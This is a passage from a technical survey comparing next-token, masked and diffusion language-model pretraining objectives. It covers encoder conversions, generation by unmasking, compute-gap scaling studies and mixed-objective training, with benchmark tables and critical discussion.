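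The finished BidirLM models compare well with masked encoders. After fine-tuning on a broad set of multilingual tasks, the 270-million-parameter version matched mmBERT-base, which is about 10 percent larger, and the 0.6-billion version beat EuroBERT-610m by more than a point. Because the encoders had different pretraining data, these results show that conversion is a practical way to get a good encoder, but they don't show that next-token prediction is the better objective.

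### Keeping the causal mask

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Causal2Vec*, argue that developers should leave the mask alone. In their view, switching to bidirectional attention interferes with what a model learned under causal attention. Their method gives the model a summary of the whole text before it starts reading:

1. A small bidirectional encoder with 110 million parameters, E5-base-v2, reads the text, and mean pooling turns its output into one vector.
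2. A two-layer network converts this vector to the length of the large model's token vectors.
3. The large model reads the task instruction, then the summary vector as if it were a token, then the text, all under its usual causal mask.
4. The last-layer vectors at the summary token and at the end of the text, joined together, form the embedding.

In "The bank was steep and muddy", the vector at "bank" still can't use "steep" directly, but it can attend to a summary that E5 computed from the whole sentence.

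Lin and colleagues trained on the same public collection of 1.5 million examples as LLM2Vec and reported higher averages on the 56 MTEB datasets:

| Base model | LLM2Vec | Best other bidirectional conversion | Causal2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 61.9 | – | 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.1 | – | 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 65.9 | 66.1 |

The next-best conversion, MGH, starts from LLM2Vec and uses more elaborate pooling. Causal2Vec beats LLM2Vec by 0.8 to 1.3 points and MGH by 0.2, which is too little to mean much. For the smallest model, Causal2Vec had the advantage of 2,000 steps of contrastive training, compared with 1,000 for LLM2Vec.

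Lin and colleagues also compared the causal and bidirectional masks directly. After contrastive training, most models scored lower with bidirectional attention, and Mistral was again the exception. With the summary token, the causal mask was ahead by 0.3 points for Sheared-LLaMA and Llama 2 and by 0.1 for Mistral. They used contrastive training alone, with no MNTP phase to adapt the models to bidirectional attention. LLM2Vec did include that phase, which could be why its conversions improved on their causal baselines.

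The large model evidently doesn't need bidirectional attention, but the complete system still has it, because a bidirectional encoder has already processed the text. An experiment that removes parts of the system better shows how much this matters. The scores are averages over 30 MTEB datasets.

| Version | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model, last-token pooling | 61.8 | 64.8 |
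| With the summary token as input | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| With the summary token in the final embedding too | 62.8 | 65.9 |
| Causal model's and E5's embeddings simply joined | 61.9 | 65.0 |

The whole addition raises the score by about one point, and 0.4 to 0.6 of that comes from using the summary token as an input. A causal model with nothing bidirectional added is therefore close to the best result after contrastive training.

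Joining the two models' embeddings without letting the large model read the summary gained almost nothing, so Causal2Vec does more than combine the outputs of two models. But the encoder, E5, contributes more than bidirectional attention, because its developers had already trained it contrastively on their own collection of text pairs. It scores 61.0 on MTEB by itself. Lin and colleagues also tested a rival method that supplies a summary without an outside encoder, by feeding each layer's last vector back to the start of the next. It scored 61.7 and 64.9, about the same as the plain causal models. Perhaps that summary is worse, or perhaps part of Causal2Vec's gain comes from E5's contrastive training rather than its bidirectional attention. Testing Causal2Vec with an encoder that has had only masked pretraining would help to separate these explanations.

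The summary does make the embedding less sensitive to how a text ends. When Lin and colleagues appended irrelevant text, Mistral with last-token pooling lost 5.4 points on retrieval and Causal2Vec lost 3.3.

All these results concern a single vector for a whole text. Lin and colleagues did not test tagging or extraction, which need a good vector for each word. Their results are weak evidence about those tasks, because one summary vector seems unlikely to give the model enough information to match each earlier word with the later words relevant to it.

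### Starting from a diffusion model

LLM2Vec and BidirLM use very little masked training. *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of a large amount, using embeddings built on DREAM-7B, a masked diffusion model. DREAM's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a next-token model, and trained it further on 580 billion tokens, so the fairest comparison is with Qwen2.5.

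Zhang, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all the models contrastively with bidirectional attention and mean pooling, on 10,000 to 16,000 examples per test. They included versions with and without LLM2Vec's MNTP phase. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Llama 3, MNTP | Mistral | Mistral, MNTP | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5, MNTP | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents | 42.0 | 52.8 | 58.6 | 52.8 | 55.9 | 62.2 |
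| Reasoning-heavy search | 24.6 | 24.1 | 23.3 | 30.6 | 27.7 | 33.2 |
| Search with detailed instructions | 18.6 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 16.6 | 16.0 | 20.9 |
| General MTEB tasks | 66.4 | – | 65.5 | – | – | 65.0 |

The paper's abstract gives DREAM's advantage on long documents as 20 percent. This is its 20-point lead over Llama 3, the weakest of the three next-token models. DREAM led Qwen2.5 with MNTP by 6.3 points and Mistral with MNTP by 3.6 points.

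Bidirectional pretraining still helped most clearly on long documents. In one task, the model has to find the document that contains a planted fact. For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the maximum length used in the contrastive training, DREAM succeeded 86.8 percent of the time, and no next-token model did better than 72.4 percent. For longer documents, DREAM succeeded 20.0 percent of the time, about the same as Mistral and Qwen2.5.

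In reasoning-heavy search, a relevant document may share few words with the query. For example, the model might have to find another problem that the same theorem solves, a task on which DREAM scored 48.3 and Qwen2.5 scored 40.2. DREAM also led at finding the theorem itself (38.9 to 34.7), but the two were nearly tied on competition mathematics (15.4 to 15.5), and DREAM was behind on programming problems (30.0 to 32.0). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found many questionable relevance labels in those last two sets, which may hide a real difference. The short MNTP phase lowered Qwen2.5's scores on all four tasks, perhaps because 1,000 steps on Wikipedia are poor preparation for mathematics and code.

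On search with detailed instructions, DREAM scored 4.3 points higher than Qwen2.5 but slightly lower than Mistral without MNTP. On 15 general MTEB tasks, it scored lower than both next-token models tested. Most texts in those tasks are short, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had expected little benefit there.

They also switched off attention to later tokens when testing the trained models. DREAM's score on finding problems with the same theorem fell from 48.3 to 0.7, and Mistral's fell from 33.7 to 9.6, which shows that both models had come to rely on later tokens, DREAM more heavily. The task itself may not require them, because both models had been trained with bidirectional attention and the mask used in the test was unfamiliar. On programming problems, Mistral's score rose from 20.7 to 34.9.

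Two other differences could explain part of DREAM's lead over Qwen2.5. First, DREAM was trained on another 580 billion tokens of text, code and mathematics. Second, Qwen2.5 had to adapt to bidirectional attention from a few thousand examples. This kind of switch lowered most models' scores in tests by Lin and colleagues, so Qwen2.5 might have done better with its original causal mask.

### Why leaderboards cannot decide

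Some of the newest encoders are trained from scratch, while others start as causal models. Lac and Wu (2026), in *NeoMME*, trained bidirectional encoders of 260 and 800 million parameters from scratch with masked diffusion, on text and images together. On a test of finding document pages from their images, the smaller one beat every other model they tested below 800 million parameters. They also list two recent encoder families that began as causal models, LFM2.5-Encoder and PPLX-Embed. Minkin (2026), in *Giga-Embeddings*, presents a 10-billion-parameter encoder that uses about 1.8 billion of its parameters for each token. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) covers text, images and audio in a single model. It is better than its predecessor on multilingual text but slightly worse on English.

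Rankings of such models don't isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, because the larger models tend to be the ones that began as next-token models. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tested a typical selection of current models. All five with more than a billion parameters began as next-token models, while most of the smaller ones are BERT-style encoders. In the March leaderboard snapshot that Boizard and colleagues reproduce, KaLM-Gemma3-12B was first with a score of 72.3 and has 11.8 billion parameters, while BidirLM-1.7B was eighteenth with 62.9.

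Training after the conversion can matter more than the conversion itself. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) and BidirLM-0.6B both build on Qwen3 models of the same size. Jina AI reports 67.7 on the multilingual benchmark, and BidirLM-0.6B scored 59.6, a gap that the starting point can't explain. Jina AI trained its model to imitate the vectors of the larger Qwen3-Embedding-4B, so its score partly reflects another model's training. Boizard and colleagues used no such teacher for BidirLM, and they removed training data that overlapped with the benchmark. KaLM-Gemma3-12B, by contrast, was trained on data related to about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks.

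Outsiders often can't correct for these differences because the companies behind the leading embedding models for text and images do not publish their full training data and recipes (Xie, 2026, *OpenEmbed*). Xie's open alternative used 51 million training pairs from 122 datasets, compared with 1.5 million examples for LLM2Vec and Causal2Vec.

Different kinds of model can also have the same average score but be good at different tasks. BidirLM-0.6B, a converted next-token model, and BGE-M3, a masked encoder of nearly the same size, both averaged 59.6. But BGE-M3 was 12 points better at matching sentences with their translations, and BidirLM-0.6B was 9 points better at clustering. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) emphasises that the ranking of models also depends on how one averages the scores. BidirLM-1.7B beats GTE-Qwen2-7B by 62.9 to 62.5 when scores are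 averaged over all tasks, but loses by 54.8 to 55.9 when they are averaged over types of task.

Masked encoders performed better than next-token models in Ettin and in the Japanese and English study by Okada and colleagues, which both compared models with matched pretraining and contrastive training. But those models have at most 1 billion parameters, and the leading embedding models have around ten times as many. Lin and colleagues think models built on next-token pretraining will probably stay ahead in practice, partly because there are few large encoders.

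## Generating text with models trained to fill in masks

Developers routinely turn next-token models into encoders, but few tried to generate text with masked models. Tay and colleagues, who built UL2, were too harsh even on the masked models of the time when they called BERT-style models "very restricted in their generative capabilities" and advised against using them. Masked diffusion models, which train at every masking rate, now write fluent text, but they need more computation in training and make errors when they fill several masks at once.

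### Prompting a masked model from 2020

*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) shows that DeBERTa, a masked model with 1.5 billion parameters released a month after OpenAI's GPT-3, can generate text without any change to its weights. The obvious method, repeatedly adding a mask after the prompt and having the model fill it, biases the model towards full stops. This is because DeBERTa saw an end-of-text token after every training text, so the input needs one too, and the token just before it is usually a full stop.

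Samuel therefore put three masks before the end token and used only the prediction for the first. "Heavy rain" becomes "Heavy rain ___ ___ ___ (end)". If the model predicts "flooded", the next input is "Heavy rain flooded ___ ___ ___ (end)". Generating text this way is slow because, with bidirectional attention, the network has to process the whole text again for every new token.

Many tests only require a model to rank given answers. A next-token model ranks them by their log-probability. The usual substitute for masked models is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which hides each token in turn and predicts it from all the others:

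$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

The pseudo-log-likelihood of a text is not its log-probability. Suppose that half the texts in a corpus are "New York" and the other half are "Los Angeles". In both texts, each word can be predicted with certainty from the other, so both get a pseudo-log-likelihood of zero, as if each had a probability of 1 instead of 0.5.

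Words made of many tokens also score too high, for the same reason. DeBERTa's tokenizer splits "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" into nine pieces, each almost perfectly predictable from the others. The word scored −2.1, while the far more common "super" scored −9.6. Samuel reduced the problem by also hiding the two tokens to the right of the scored one. In the city example, "New" then gets 0.5 and "York" gets 1, so their product is correct. Samuel and Charpentier later found that scores of this kind generally rank answers better than the masked diffusion bound does, and take a sixth of the time to compute.

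The table compares DeBERTa with the GPT-3 model of similar size. Each prompt contains one worked example. Translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation, and the other scores are mostly accuracies.

| Test | How the model answers | DeBERTa, 1.5B | GPT-3, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | ranking | 68.4 | 57.8 |
| Text completion and pronouns | ranking | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| Common sense and school science | ranking | 52.7 | 53.3 |
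| Factual questions from memory | writing | 7.3 | 13.7 |
| Translation | writing | 13.8 | 18.8 |

DeBERTa beat GPT-3 only on tests where it ranked answers, and it trailed on both kinds of test where it had to write them. It averaged 21.6 to GPT-3's 26.5 when translating into English, but only 5.9 to GPT-3's 14.3 when translating out of English. DeBERTa's translation scores probably reflect its training text, which was entirely English.

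The objective seems to matter more on factual questions. Samuel suggests that a masked model has less need to store facts because it can often find them in the surrounding text during training. DeBERTa's corpus was also almost ten times smaller than GPT-3's, but the largest Ettin encoder and decoder trained on the same text, and the gap between them on TriviaQA, one of these tests, was even wider.

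Besides the objective, training computation may explain DeBERTa's lead on SuperGLUE, because DeBERTa used more than three times as much of it as the GPT-3 model.

### Writing by unmasking

DeBERTa had to continue a text from its beginning, which its training had hardly prepared it for. A masked diffusion model can start from nothing but masks and fill them in any order. LLaDA, the first general-purpose model of this kind with 8 billion parameters, works as follows:

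1. Put a fixed number of masks after the prompt.
2. Predict a token for every mask in one pass through the network.
3. Keep the predictions with the highest probability and mask the others again.
4. Repeat until no masks are left.

With five masks and three steps, the model might fill in "rain" and "the" first, then "Heavy" and "valley", and finally "flooded", when the words on both sides are already in place. A next-token model needs 100 passes to write 100 tokens, whereas a diffusion model can use 100, 50 or 10, depending on how many steps the user chooses.

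In this plain form, the model can never change a token once it has kept it, and the length of the answer must be set in advance. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes ways around both limits. Remasking hides some of the finished tokens again so that the model can replace them. Block diffusion writes the text in blocks from left to right, unmasking the tokens within each block. The model can keep adding blocks for as long as necessary, and it can store the keys and values of finished blocks as a next-token model does.

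Some developers replace tokens in the training text with random tokens instead of masks, and train the model to restore the originals. This method, called uniform-state diffusion, lets the model revise any token at any step. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models typically train faster and reach a lower perplexity, but random-token models are better suited to generating text in few steps.

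### Filling several masks at once

Suppose that a model has learned the two-city corpus perfectly and starts from two masks. For the first position it gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each, and for the second, "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each. These predictions are correct. But if the model draws both words in the same pass, neither draw can take account of the other:

| Output | Share of the corpus | Both masks filled at once | One mask at a time |
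|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| New Angeles | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Los York | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Half of the outputs are wrong. Better training could not fix this, because no pair of separate distributions produces only the two real cities in equal shares. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", which mixes "she sells" and "they sell".

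Keeping only the most confident predictions avoids many of these errors. If the most likely token at each of two positions has a probability of at least 0.99, sampling both at once gives a different pair at most 2 percent of the time. A model can therefore fill in many tokens per pass where the text is predictable and fewer where several options are plausible.

Kuiper and Bagheri (2026), in *BYOD*, measured how quality depends on the number of steps. They had LLaDA and several next-token models that they had converted to masked diffusion write answers of up to 128 tokens to 100 open questions. A separate next-token model, Microsoft's Phi-4, then computed the perplexity of the answers:

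| Model | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps | Original next-token model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 | – |
| Converted Gemma 2 9B | 14.6 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Converted Llama 3.1 8B | 19.4 | 10.5 | 5.1 | 2.5 |

Generating four tokens per step instead of one roughly doubled LLaDA's perplexity and more than tripled that of the converted models. In a sample about Amsterdam, the converted Gemma wrote fluently at one token per step, but at four it called the city the "capital and largest of the Netherlands".

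Comparisons between models are less reliable because Phi-4 also assigns low perplexity to repetitive text. LLaDA's text has a lower perplexity than the original Gemma's (2.8 versus 3.0), but LLaDA repeated words more.

### How much more computation training takes

Filling in one token at a time avoids the errors that come from filling in several at once, but the model still has to learn more from the same text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* that masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much training computation as next-token prediction to reach the same likelihood. The loss fell at a comparable rate for both as computation grew. Sahoo and colleagues reproduced the factor of 16 and reduced it to about 14 by using the less noisy training loss that drops the weight $1/t$.

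In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues used about 1,700 training runs to lower the estimated compute gap much further, to between 3.0 and 7.8 times (*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*). All these studies compare models along curves of equal computation. For a budget of, say, $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, researchers train several models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that each run uses the whole budget. A model that is too small cannot learn enough, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so the loss plotted against size forms a U whose lowest point is the best loss for that budget.

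Repeating this for several budgets $C$ gives a series of best losses, to which one fits a power law. Wang, He and colleagues obtained

$$L_{\text{next-token}} = 40.95\, C^{-0.0618}, \qquad L_{\text{masked}} = 57.87\, C^{-0.0659}$$

At $10^{20}$ operations, the next-token model's loss is about 2.38 and the masked model's is about 2.78. The next-token model reaches 2.78 with only about $7.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, so the masked model needs 12.8 times as much computation to reach the same loss. The factor is large because the masked model's loss is 17 percent higher, and doubling the computation lowers the next-token loss by only 4 percent.

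They changed how they scored the models and then how they built them:

| Model | Scored by | Computation relative to next-token |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion over the whole text | likelihood bound | 17.8 |
| The same models | exact likelihood | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | exact likelihood | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, encoder-decoder | exact likelihood | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8, encoder-decoder | exact likelihood | 4.6 |
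| Blocks of 4, encoder-decoder | exact likelihood | 3.0 |

The first reduction comes from fairer scoring. The diffusion bound averages over random orders of filling the masks, but in practice the model next fills the position where it is most confident. To score a text under that order, Wang, He and colleagues start with every token hidden, reveal the true token at the position where the model is most confident, and repeat until the whole text is visible. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the revealed tokens gives the probability of the text. Each choice of position depends only on tokens already revealed, so the probabilities of all texts still sum to one.

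The other reductions come from different models, and most of them make the model more like a next-token model. A model with blocks of one token would predict every token from the text before it. So the factor of 3.0 does not apply to a model that can fill in a text in any order. The best estimate for such a model is still about 13. Small blocks also limit speed, because a model with blocks of four tokens can write at most four tokens per pass.

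The encoder-decoder arrangement saves computation in a different way. Block training in a single stack runs each text through all the layers twice, once clean and once with masks. With separate stacks, the encoder processes the clean copy and the decoder processes the masked one, so each copy passes through only some of the layers.

The number of scored tokens explains only a small part of the factor of 13. A masking rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 100% hides half the tokens on average, which would account for a factor of about two. The rest is probably because the masked model has a harder task. A next-token model learns to predict each token from one context, the tokens before it, while a masked model has to predict it from any selection of the other tokens.

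These figures come from small models trained with a single random seed. For blocks of 16 and 32, the gap persisted at three times the largest compute budget used in the fit, but that is still far below the $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations that Samuel estimates for training DeBERTa.

### When likelihood is a poor guide

In the experiments by Wang, He and colleagues, models with a better likelihood usually also did better on multiple-choice benchmarks. But comparing likelihoods can be misleading when only bounds are available and the models use different kinds of noise, because nobody knows how far each bound is from the true value. Likelihood also does not measure how well a model writes in few steps.

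Sahoo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning, and on the GSM8K school mathematics problems after fine-tuning. On GSM8K, every model generated its solutions from left to right, one token at a time.

| Model | Easy ARC science questions | PIQA, everyday physics | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
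| Next-token | 72.7 | 78.1 | 62.9 |
| Masked diffusion | 50.5 | 62.2 | 58.8 |
| Random-token diffusion | 53.4 | 62.7 | 65.8 |

The random-token model was the least efficient of the three when measured by its likelihood bound, needing about 23 times as much computation as next-token prediction, but it wrote the most correct solutions. The masked model scored 22 points below the next-token model on the science questions but only 4 points below it on GSM8K.

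Scoring by the bound probably explains little of the gap on multiple-choice questions. When Wang, He and colleagues replaced the bound with the exact likelihood, the accuracy of their plain masked models rose by only 0.4 points. The fine-tuning may matter more, because its 385,000 worked problems could have taught all three models much of what they needed for GSM8K.

### Training on the same text many times

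The compute studies used plenty of fresh text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared the objectives when models train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. The next-token models were better at first but soon stopped improving and began to overfit. The masked diffusion models kept improving and ended with a lower loss on new text and better results on other tasks. The paper also derives a formula for the amount of computation at which masked diffusion overtakes next-token prediction.

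*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found the same crossover at several model sizes, although most of its training settings had been tuned for next-token models.

Training repeatedly on the same text affects next-token and masked models differently. On every pass over "Heavy rain flooded the valley", a next-token model makes the same five predictions from the same contexts. For a masked model, the hidden words usually change from one pass to the next, since there are 31 ways to hide at least one of the five. Masked models before diffusion already relied on this variation. DeBERTa, for example, made dozens of passes over its corpus.

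*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the advantage mainly to dropping tokens from the input rather than to the diffusion objective. It reports that other kinds of random disturbance help next-token models too, as we would expect if the varied damage to the input is what helps. Next-token models did as well or better when training included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The crossover therefore reflects how the next-token models were trained as much as it reflects masked prediction.

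### Turning next-token models into diffusion models

A developer can avoid most of the extra training by starting from a finished next-token model. DREAM, whose vectors did well on long documents, started this way and took another 580 billion tokens of training. Kuiper and Bagheri tried the conversion with at most 102 million. They took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, removed the causal mask, and used LoRA to train them to fill in masked tokens, as in LLM2Vec. Each conversion took three to four hours on one graphics processor.

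To check that the converted models could use later text, they gave them inputs such as "Answer: ___. COPY: apple." The instruction was to fill the blank with the word after "COPY". A causal model cannot do this, because the blank comes before the word. Adding the later word changed the prediction in every test of every converted model, so information did flow from right to left. Using it correctly was another matter:

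| Model | Copied the right word |
|---|---|
| Converted Gemma 2 9B | 100% |
| Converted Ministral 8B | 100% |
| Converted Llama 3.1 8B | 90% |
| Converted Qwen2.5 7B | 20% |
| LLaDA | 100% |

No model ever gave the right answer without the later word. Doubling the training lowered the converted Llama's score from 90 to 70 percent, so even this simple skill was not stable.

On ordinary benchmarks, the drop in scores from conversion depended on how much text the model had to write. The table shows averages over five multiple-choice tests, two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

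| Model | Multiple choice, converted | Multiple choice, original | Mathematics, converted | Mathematics, original | Programming, converted | Programming, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8 | 59.2 | 46.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.2 | 61.8 | 48.0 | 85.2 | 36.8 | 82.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.2 | 53.8 | 43.2 | 72.4 | 40.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6 | 53.4 | 45.6 | 67.2 | 37.2 | 63.6 |

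Three of the four converted models matched or slightly beat their originals on multiple-choice tests, where they had an advantage because the conversion data included practice questions from three of the five tests. In mathematics and programming, every converted model lost more than 20 points.

Some of the programs were not valid code. In the longer-trained Llama conversion, 28.0 percent of the answers to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, failed to parse, as did 8.8 percent on MBPP, a similar set. The original Llama had no parsing failures. Typical errors were a missing bracket or a repeated keyword, as in "defdef". The converted model's solve rate on HumanEval was 28 percentage points lower than the original's, so syntax errors could account for the whole gap, but only if every broken program was otherwise correct. On MBPP, they could account for at most a third of the gap.

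Kuiper and Bagheri note that such errors are consistent with filling several masks at once, though they do not claim to have shown the cause. But they allowed 256 steps for 256 tokens on HumanEval and 128 steps for 128 tokens on MBPP, so the models should have filled about one mask per step. A more likely cause is that the short conversion left the models with poor predictions, or that the models chose some tokens too early and could not revise them.

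Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, obtained better conversions by holding on to more of the original model. They added a second loss to the masked one, which rewards the converted model for keeping its vectors close to those of the original in every layer:

$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \left(1 - \cos(h_{\text{converted}}, h_{\text{original}})\right)$$

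Here $h$ is the vector at a given position and layer, and $\lambda$ is 10. The original model processes the clean text with causal attention, while the converted model processes the masked text with bidirectional attention.

After 200,000 training steps, Peng and colleagues gave each model ten attempts at every HumanEval problem. The added loss raised the share of problems solved at least once from 24.9 to 31.0 percent for Qwen3-0.6B and from 31.1 to 40.5 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. Much of what next-token training stores in the vectors is evidently useful for filling masks too. They go further and suggest that representations of language are universal regardless of the order in which text is generated, but their tests covered only programming.

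### The strongest diffusion models

The best diffusion models are now much better than these small conversions. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a conversion of Gemma 4, a next-token model with 25 billion parameters, using less than a tenth of the original training tokens. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of masks and refines blocks of 256 tokens, usually in about 12 steps. It can also write from left to right with the same weights. Google DeepMind compared it with Gemma 4 and other diffusion models on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

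| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, left to right | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| Gemma 4 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash, 100B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
| Nemotron Diffusion, 14B | 40.0 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 49 |
| Mercury 2 | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |

LLaDA and Nemotron generate text by filling in masks. The models' speeds are only roughly comparable because they ran on different hardware, and Gemma 4 also used a method that drafts several tokens ahead.

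The two DiffusionGemma rows help separate the points lost to the conversion from those lost to generating text in parallel. On AIME, DiffusionGemma trails Gemma 4 by 19.2 points, and generating from left to right recovers 15.1 of them. On LiveCodeBench, it recovers only 2.3 of 8.0 points, so most of the loss there seems to come from the conversion. This split is approximate because the model also generated longer chains of reasoning when it worked from left to right.

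On 19 October 2026, Inception released Mercury 3, which it calls the most capable diffusion language model to date. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model matches or outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and writes 1,068 tokens per second, four to eight times as many as they do. *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) also places it level with the low and middle tiers of those companies' models. Inception does not say whether Mercury 3 uses masks.

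DiffusionGemma and Nemotron Diffusion owe much of their ability to next-token pretraining, so they cannot show what a model learns from filling gaps alone. iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA with 8 billion parameters, is a better test because its developers trained it from scratch as a diffusion model, on 12 trillion tokens. Kuiper and Bagheri list its published results, which the table sets beside their own tests of two next-token models:

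| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLLaDA 8B | 89.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.0 | 78.4 | 89.0 |

The test conditions differed, so small gaps between scores mean little. But iLLaDA wrote correct solutions to almost nine in ten GSM8K problems without any next-token pretraining.

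## Training one model on both objectives

If the pretraining objective determines what a model is good for, a model trained on both objectives should be good at both encoding and generation. Recent experiments show that one network can be trained on both objectives without getting much worse at next-token prediction, and that next-token training greatly improves masked prediction. There is much less evidence about encoding, because few researchers who train such models test it.

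### Early mixtures

XLNet (2019) predicts tokens one at a time in random order, so a prediction can depend on words from both sides. GLM generates missing spans as T5 does, but with a single stack of layers. UL2 mixes three tasks: ordinary span corruption, a harder version with very long spans or very many missing tokens, and continuing a prefix. A special token marks which task each example uses. Tay and colleagues report that UL2 beat T5-like and GPT-like baselines in all nine of their test setups, and that the choice of training task mattered much more than the architecture.

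Yi Tay, who co-led that work, later argued in the essay *What happened to BERT & T5?* that filling gaps complements next-token prediction but can't replace it. Tay's main reason is that gap-filling has less "loss exposure", meaning that it scores only a small part of the text, so a model learns less from the same computation. Tay adds that the rearranged inputs are awkward preparation for prompts with worked examples. In Tay's experience, gap-filling still produces better representations for some tasks, and models that fine-tune better, especially at small sizes.

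Loss exposure is only part of the explanation, since the number of scored tokens accounts for little of the extra computation that masked diffusion needs. Later experiments mostly support Tay's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the explanation.

### Fifty models with different mixtures

Samuel and Charpentier ran the most systematic test. Their loss is a weighted sum,

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{next-token}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{masked}}$$

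where $L_{\text{masked}}$ is the masked diffusion bound. The masked half uses masked next-token prediction (MNTP), as in GPT-BERT, their earlier model, so one ordinary transformer can run in two modes with the same weights. Only the input and the attention mask differ between next-token mode and masked mode.

They trained each model on 256 processors and assigned each processor one of the two objectives. With $\alpha = 63/64$, for example, 252 processors did next-token prediction and four did masked prediction. According to an erratum, the training code mistakenly doubled the next-token loss, so masked prediction had half the relative weight given by the formula.

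Each of the 50 models had 470 million parameters and trained on 32 billion tokens. Some trained once on 32 billion different tokens, while others made up to 128 passes over a smaller sample. Samuel and Charpentier did not fine-tune the models before testing them on nine tasks in which the model ranks given answers. They rescaled the scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. The table shows the best mixture for three amounts of repetition. In the last column, the same mixed model processes the question bidirectionally and then scores the answer from left to right.

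| Passes over the text | Next-token share in the best mixture | Next-token training only | Mixture | Mixture, prompt read bidirectionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63/64 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 32 | 3/4 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 25.0 |
| 128 | 1/8 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |

With fresh text, the mixture's lead of 0.8 points is too small to count as a gain. The mixture scored higher on five tasks and lower on four, and more than half of the lead comes from OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions. The table also compares the best of several mixtures with a single next-token model. Samuel and Charpentier call the differences between next-token shares of 15/16 and 1 negligible. The conclusion that a little masked training did no harm is better supported.

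After 128 passes, the mixture scored twice as high as next-token training alone. The next-token model had learned quickly at first but then overfitted so badly that its scores fell, so part of the difference comes from training it for too long. Dropout might also have helped it, as it did for next-token models in other experiments with repeated text.

Next-token training can repeat a text about 16 times before overfitting becomes a problem, so Samuel and Charpentier recommend giving it about that many passes and leaving the rest to masked prediction. In the best mixture for 128 passes, next-token training got one eighth of them, or 16. In the best mixture for 32 passes, it got three quarters, or 24, which is still below the roughly 32 at which they saw overfitting.

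In masked mode, the best mixtures also beat pure masked diffusion, by 25.3 to 21.4 with 32 passes and by 23.0 to 21.0 with 128. The lead was wider on fresh text, even though the mixed model had trained on masked prediction for only half a billion of its 32 billion tokens, while the pure masked model had used all 32 billion for it. A model can evidently learn most of what it needs for filling gaps from next-token prediction. The conversions of finished models, which take little compute, also suggest this. But masked diffusion learns slowly, so the pure masked models may simply have needed much longer training.

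Reading the prompt bidirectionally added 1.0 to 1.4 points without further training. Training on bidirectional attention and left-to-right prediction separately was enough, even though the models had never been trained to combine a bidirectional prompt with a left-to-right answer. Next-token models usually need extra training before they can use a bidirectional prompt.

### Why did mixing hurt in 2022?

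These results seem to contradict those of Artetxe and colleagues, whose hybrids were worse than plain next-token models at next-token prediction at all five sizes. The causal hybrid's perplexity was 4 to 5 percent higher throughout, and its average on zero-shot tasks was 0.9 to 1.6 points lower. The two studies mixed the objectives very differently:

| | Artetxe and colleagues, causal hybrid | Samuel and Charpentier, fresh text |
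|---|---|---|
| Masked training | 15% of tokens in 90% of documents | 1/64 of the text |
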